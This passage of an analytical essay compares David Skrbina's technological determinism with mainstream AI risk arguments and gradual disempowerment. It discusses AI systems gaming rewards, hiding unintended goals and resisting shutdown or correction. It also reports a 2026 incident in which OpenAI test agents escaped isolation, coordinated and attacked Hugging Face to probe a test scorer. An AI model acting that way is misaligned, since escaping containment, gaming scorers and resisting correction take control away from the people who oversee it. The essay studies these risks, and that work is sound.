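The evidence does not support this. BP calculated in 2021 that the world's proved coal reserves would last about 139 years at the 2020 rate of mining. In 2019, the year of the interview, the energy researcher Paul Brockway and colleagues estimated that fossil fuels returned about thirty units of energy for every unit used to extract them, or about six when the energy used to turn them into electricity and petrol was included. The second ratio was falling, so Skrbina was right about the direction, but it was still far from the break-even point he described.

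His reply also weakens the case for his plan, because the sooner a rollback succeeded, the more fuel would remain in the ground. People would also inherit huge amounts of refined metal. Hsu added that they could burn wood in blast furnaces, and that suppressing technology would require a strictly enforced ban, perhaps backed by violence. Skrbina replied, "Conceivably," but said that rebuilding would take centuries and that the people of that time would have to decide what to do.

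### Why not limit AI alone?

If countries could verify a worldwide rollback of technology, they could surely verify a limit on AI, which is a far smaller task. Training the most advanced AI takes large numbers of specialised chips, which come from a few suppliers, and data centres that use a lot of electricity. To enforce a rollback, inspectors would have to watch the chips and data centres as well as power stations, factories, farms and hospitals.

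Skrbina could reply that it is easier to see whether a country has an electricity grid than to know what a program in a data centre is doing. Better algorithms could also let people train dangerous systems on fewer chips, so a limit on chips might not stop them. These serious difficulties are probably the best reason to think abolishing a technology could be easier to verify than restricting it.

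But a century-long rollback would leave data centres running for years or decades, and countries would have to limit AI in the meantime or it might escape their control before they had dismantled it. Skrbina seems to accept that such limits would come first, since he told Barrett that an international appeal to give up "the most dangerous technologies" might lead to giving up others. A treaty on AI would then be an early step in his plan, and if his five reasons show that such a treaty is impossible, they rule out the rollback too.

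### Attempts at restraint in 2026

By early December 2026, American politicians and companies had put forward several plans to restrain AI, all far more modest than Skrbina's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

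The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, has produced firmer promises. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. But the commitments are voluntary and not legally binding.

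Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went furthest with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they introduced in September 2026. It would pause advanced AI development and outlaw superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans at nearly every mental task. It would also outlaw systems that show warning signs listed in the bill. The magazine Reason argued in November that the bill would criminalise today's AI. If so, it would be a small rollback of the kind Skrbina wants. Congress has not passed the bill, so it is not binding either.

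Sanders often sounds like Skrbina. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* criticises Sanders for describing AI as an independent force acting on Americans, when most scholars think society shapes technology. But Sanders wants Congress to stop that force, so he must think people can still control it.

These plans fit some of Skrbina's premises. Amodei is asking for rules that would bind his rivals as well as his own company, as one would expect if no company feels able to slow down alone. But it is too early to conclude that restraint has failed. Chemists first warned about chlorofluorocarbons in 1974, and governments took thirteen years to agree on the Montreal Protocol. The more pressing worry is that governments may not have that long to agree on rules for AI.

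## How his argument differs from the usual case for AI risk

Most people who want governments to act quickly on AI have a narrower fear than Skrbina's. They worry that a particular AI system could acquire goals nobody gave it and become too capable to stop. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of this argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). The AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares gave a starker one in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

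### An AI system with the wrong goals

The usual case for AI risk begins with training. Developers adjust billions of numbers inside a modern AI system until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing its goals line by line, and the score may reward the wrong thing. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. It never finished the race, because it earned more points by circling and hitting the same few targets repeatedly.

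Yudkowsky and Soares think that even a well-chosen score would not solve the problem, because many different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training. They compare training with evolution. Our ancestors evolved a taste for sweetness because sweet food gave them energy, but people later invented sweeteners that contain almost none.

Greater intelligence would not necessarily correct a bad goal. Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, a claim he calls the orthogonality thesis. In *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), his review of Bostrom's book, Brundage explains that someone as intelligent as Einstein could, without contradiction, want above all to count blades of grass.

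Some intermediate steps help with nearly every goal. A machine built to count blades of grass cannot count them once it is switched off, and it can count more with more computers. Bostrom therefore expects systems with very different goals to protect themselves, resist changes to those goals, improve their own abilities and acquire resources. A superintelligence would also foresee people's attempts to correct it, and it might behave well until it was strong enough to resist them. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and they call for an international halt.

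The risk depends a great deal on how far-reaching the unintended goals are. A system with the goal of getting as much as possible of something can always use more factories, while one that only has to finish today's task has little use for them.

The argument has also changed since 2014. Brundage wrote that an AI's designers control its motivations, so he emphasised the danger of a machine following a badly worded instruction too literally. If someone told it to keep people safe and happy, it might "entomb everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips", as Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong put it. Today's language models usually understand what people mean, so this worry looks dated. It is harder to make a system care about what it understands, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that developers can do it.

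Skrbina's argument needs none of these steps. It differs on four points:

| | The usual argument | Skrbina's argument |
|---|---|---|
| What escapes control | A particular AI system | Technology as a whole |
| Why | Training gives it unintended goals, and it becomes too capable to correct | Order grows everywhere by its own rules, and people carry the process forward |
| When it began | It would begin with a sufficiently capable AI | With the first atoms, speeding up in the Industrial Revolution |
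| What would help | Solving alignment, or not building superintelligence | Dismantling advanced technology over about a century |

If every AI company closed tomorrow, the danger described in the usual case for AI risk would disappear, at least for a while. Skrbina would still see cars, phones and power stations as part of a world slipping out of control. Bostrom would welcome a superintelligence that served widely shared ideals, and he wants society to speed up technologies that protect against catastrophe. Skrbina's rollback of technology would rule out even a superintelligence that served those ideals.

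The usual argument is also easier to test than Skrbina's, because researchers can experiment on an AI system but not on technology as a whole. For example, they can put a system in a simulated office, tell it that someone is about to switch it off, and see what it does.

### Losing influence without a takeover

Bostrom took seriously the possibility that one AI project would pull far ahead of the rest of the world. The economist Robin Hanson thought this implausible, arguing that intelligence consists of many separate skills and that no single project could improve them all much faster than everyone else. Even if Hanson is right, the world could fill up with competing AI systems, and people might lose control in a different way.

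Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen even if AI improved slowly and never plotted against anyone. They observe that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well at present, partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or going on strike. The more important reason is that these systems need people. American workers have received about 60% of national output for over a century, so businesses have had customers with money to spend. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and the soldiers and officials can refuse orders. Even a harmful ideology needs living believers, which limits how much damage it can do.

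AI could remove that need. A company that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to one that did not, and governments would face similar pressure from their rivals. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states funded by oil, which can ignore their citizens because they do not depend on taxing them. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would be in the same position. It could distribute the money, but citizens would then depend on the state for their income and have even less power over it.

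At first people might be richer than ever but matter less to the economy. In the worst case, they could no longer afford land, energy or food, because AI systems would put these to more profitable use. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in such an economy to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they do not understand.

Skrbina told Hsu that governments use technology to control and manipulate people, and that entertainment and drugs make an unhealthy system bearable. Kulveit and colleagues likewise imagine a future in which absorbing virtual worlds and pleasant drugs are cheap while necessities are expensive. Like Skrbina, they blame incentives more than malicious people and think that fixing machines one at a time would not address the problem.

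Kulveit and colleagues think AI breaks with earlier technology because it could replace people at almost every mental task. A calculator took over arithmetic, but someone still had to know what to calculate. Skrbina, by contrast, thinks AI continues a process in which technology was already taking away people's independence.

The history of industrialisation supports Kulveit and colleagues over Skrbina here. Machinery made many workers miserable, but factories needed those workers, who used strikes and votes to win shorter hours and better pay. People now live more than twice as long on average as they did in 1800. Skrbina might answer that industry treated workers well only while it needed them. That is quite possibly true, but the answer relies on Kulveit and colleagues' explanation rather than his own.

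Their remedies also differ. Kulveit and colleagues want to measure how much influence people are losing, limit AI's influence, strengthen human control and find ways to keep whole societies serving human interests. They suggest tracking AI's share of the economy and its share of major corporate decisions. If people kept their influence while AI became much more capable, these figures would count against the theory. Skrbina offers no comparable test. But Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process, so their advantage over him is more in their analysis of the problem than in their solution.

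The diagnosis is also open to dispute. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose power. People who lose their jobs to AI will still have votes for some time, and they might use them to interrupt that progress. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI companies to spend their growing wealth on influencing politics and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades. But the tobacco companies eventually lost, and the share of American adults who smoked fell from about 42% in 1965 to about 11% by the early 2020s. It is unclear whether voters would have as long to respond to AI.

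### Dafoe's determinism without metaphysics

Allan Dafoe explains why people might fail to stop a technology they dislike without assuming that the universe tends towards technology. In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), he attributes this failure to military and economic competition. Any group can ignore a new technology, but if another group adopts it and gains an advantage, the rest must eventually follow or lose resources to that group. In a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Dafoe said that technology "merely opens the door" and that competition "forces us through".

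Dafoe uses this to settle part of the dispute between determinists and constructivists. Scholars who study a single workshop or committee find people making choices, while those who study several centuries find trends that nobody seems to have chosen. Dafoe compares them to scientists studying water, where one sees wind making ripples, another sees the moon moving the tides, and both are right. This is a much better reply to Feenberg than Skrbina's, because it explains how a trend can emerge from many free choices.

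Dafoe's main example is Japan. By his account, the Tokugawa shoguns gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, until Japan had lost the technology. The arrangement lasted roughly two centuries. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American steamships and demanded that Japan open to trade. Japan went through a revolution and began to industrialise very quickly.

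Historians would qualify the story, since the shoguns restricted guns but didn't eliminate them, and farmers kept many to scare off wild boar. But Japan did fall far behind in weapons while the sea protected it. The arrival of a few foreign ships was enough to end this, and Japan quickly caught up. This is probably the closest historical example of Skrbina's rollback.

The theory can be stretched too far. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe, objected that Britain hardly plans its cities or housing with a French invasion in mind. Dafoe replied that military competition has declined but that arguments about national security still influence governments. He also thinks people absorb outside threats into their habits and beliefs. He may be right, but if competition can work through beliefs without any visible rival, it is hard to find a case that would refute the theory.

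Still, Dafoe's determinism applies most strongly where a technology gives a large advantage that rivals can exploit, so agreements between rivals can weaken it. This determinism accounts for the "semi-autonomous" system Skrbina described to Hsu.

Dafoe shares some of Skrbina's doubts about steering technology. Choosing a safer path requires finding two paths that would both work and predicting where each one leads, and he considers both tasks very hard. But he thinks the attempt is worthwhile, and compares AI safety research to inventing the seat belt before the car.

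### When a model builds its successor

Suppose an AI company has a model that could design and train the next one in three months, while the company's researchers would need a year. The company has to decide whether to let its model do the work, and a rival with a similar model faces the same decision.

On Dafoe's theory it probably will, because waiting could cost it customers and investors. A rule that bound both companies might change its answer.

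Yudkowsky and Soares would worry that the present model has picked up a goal nobody intended. It could pass this goal on to its successor, perhaps through a training detail that the company's reviewers missed, and the successor would be harder to correct. Successfully aligning both models would remove this danger, though someone could still misuse an obedient model.

Kulveit argues that the trouble could begin even if both models did exactly what the company asked. Once the researchers were no longer needed, they could not slow the company down by refusing to work. The managers would understand less of each new design and rely more on the model's advice about it. If banks and ministries made similar decisions, people could lose most of their influence even if no machine disobeyed them. Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual AI systems is "not sufficient".

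Skrbina's answer has to be inferred from his view that technical fixes often bring the opposite of what people wanted. If so, successful alignment could make things worse. A company that would hesitate to hand its research to a deceptive model would gladly hand everything to one it could trust, and its rivals would do the same. After several generations, perhaps nobody could build or repair an AI system without help from another.

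This is plausible but incomplete. Safe lifts made it possible to build towers that nobody could comfortably live in without lifts. But few people feel enslaved by lifts, and depending on something is mainly a problem when it stops serving you and you cannot do without it. An aligned model could reduce the danger by explaining its designs clearly enough for people to take the work back. However, the company would have to want this, and clear explanations take time that its rival might not spend.

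Much also depends on whom the model is aligned with. Kulveit's worry remains if the model simply obeys the company. A model that serves humanity's long-term interests might refuse to build a successor that would leave people powerless, which could be a good outcome, though the model would have made the decision.

### What the Hugging Face attack supports

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that they belonged to a larger group of supposedly isolated agents that had found a way to communicate, and that their main aim seemed to be learning how the test's automatic scorer worked.

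The attack supports the first step of the usual argument, since OpenAI did not intend its agents to behave this way. It is weaker evidence for the later steps, because the agents were trying to get good scores on a test and showed no clear sign of wanting power for its own sake. It has little bearing on gradual disempowerment, in which whole societies come to need people less. Skrbina's thesis also predicts such accidents, but they are weak evidence for it because any theory that allows for engineers' mistakes predicts them too.

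An alignment researcher could reply to Skrbina that people can find and fix specific failures by isolating agents better, watching them more closely and no longer rewarding them for cheating. Aircraft are much more complicated than they were in the 1960s, but flying, like driving, has become far safer because investigators study crashes and regulators order changes. So a technology can become more complex without escaping human control.

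Skrbina's best answer would be that OpenAI missed a chance to act. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their testing environments. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

He could add that METR's investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. If each repair encourages companies to run more agents, and checking those agents takes still more AI, people could fall further behind even if they fixed every known fault.

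This is a serious worry, but a company in a hurry would also be likely to miss warnings, and a law could make it slow down. The comparison with aviation fails for a different reason. Investigators can study a plane crash and learn from it, but they might not survive the escape of a superintelligence. That is a good reason to be less patient with AI than with aircraft, but it comes from Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares, and it would hold even if the rest of technology were perfectly under control.
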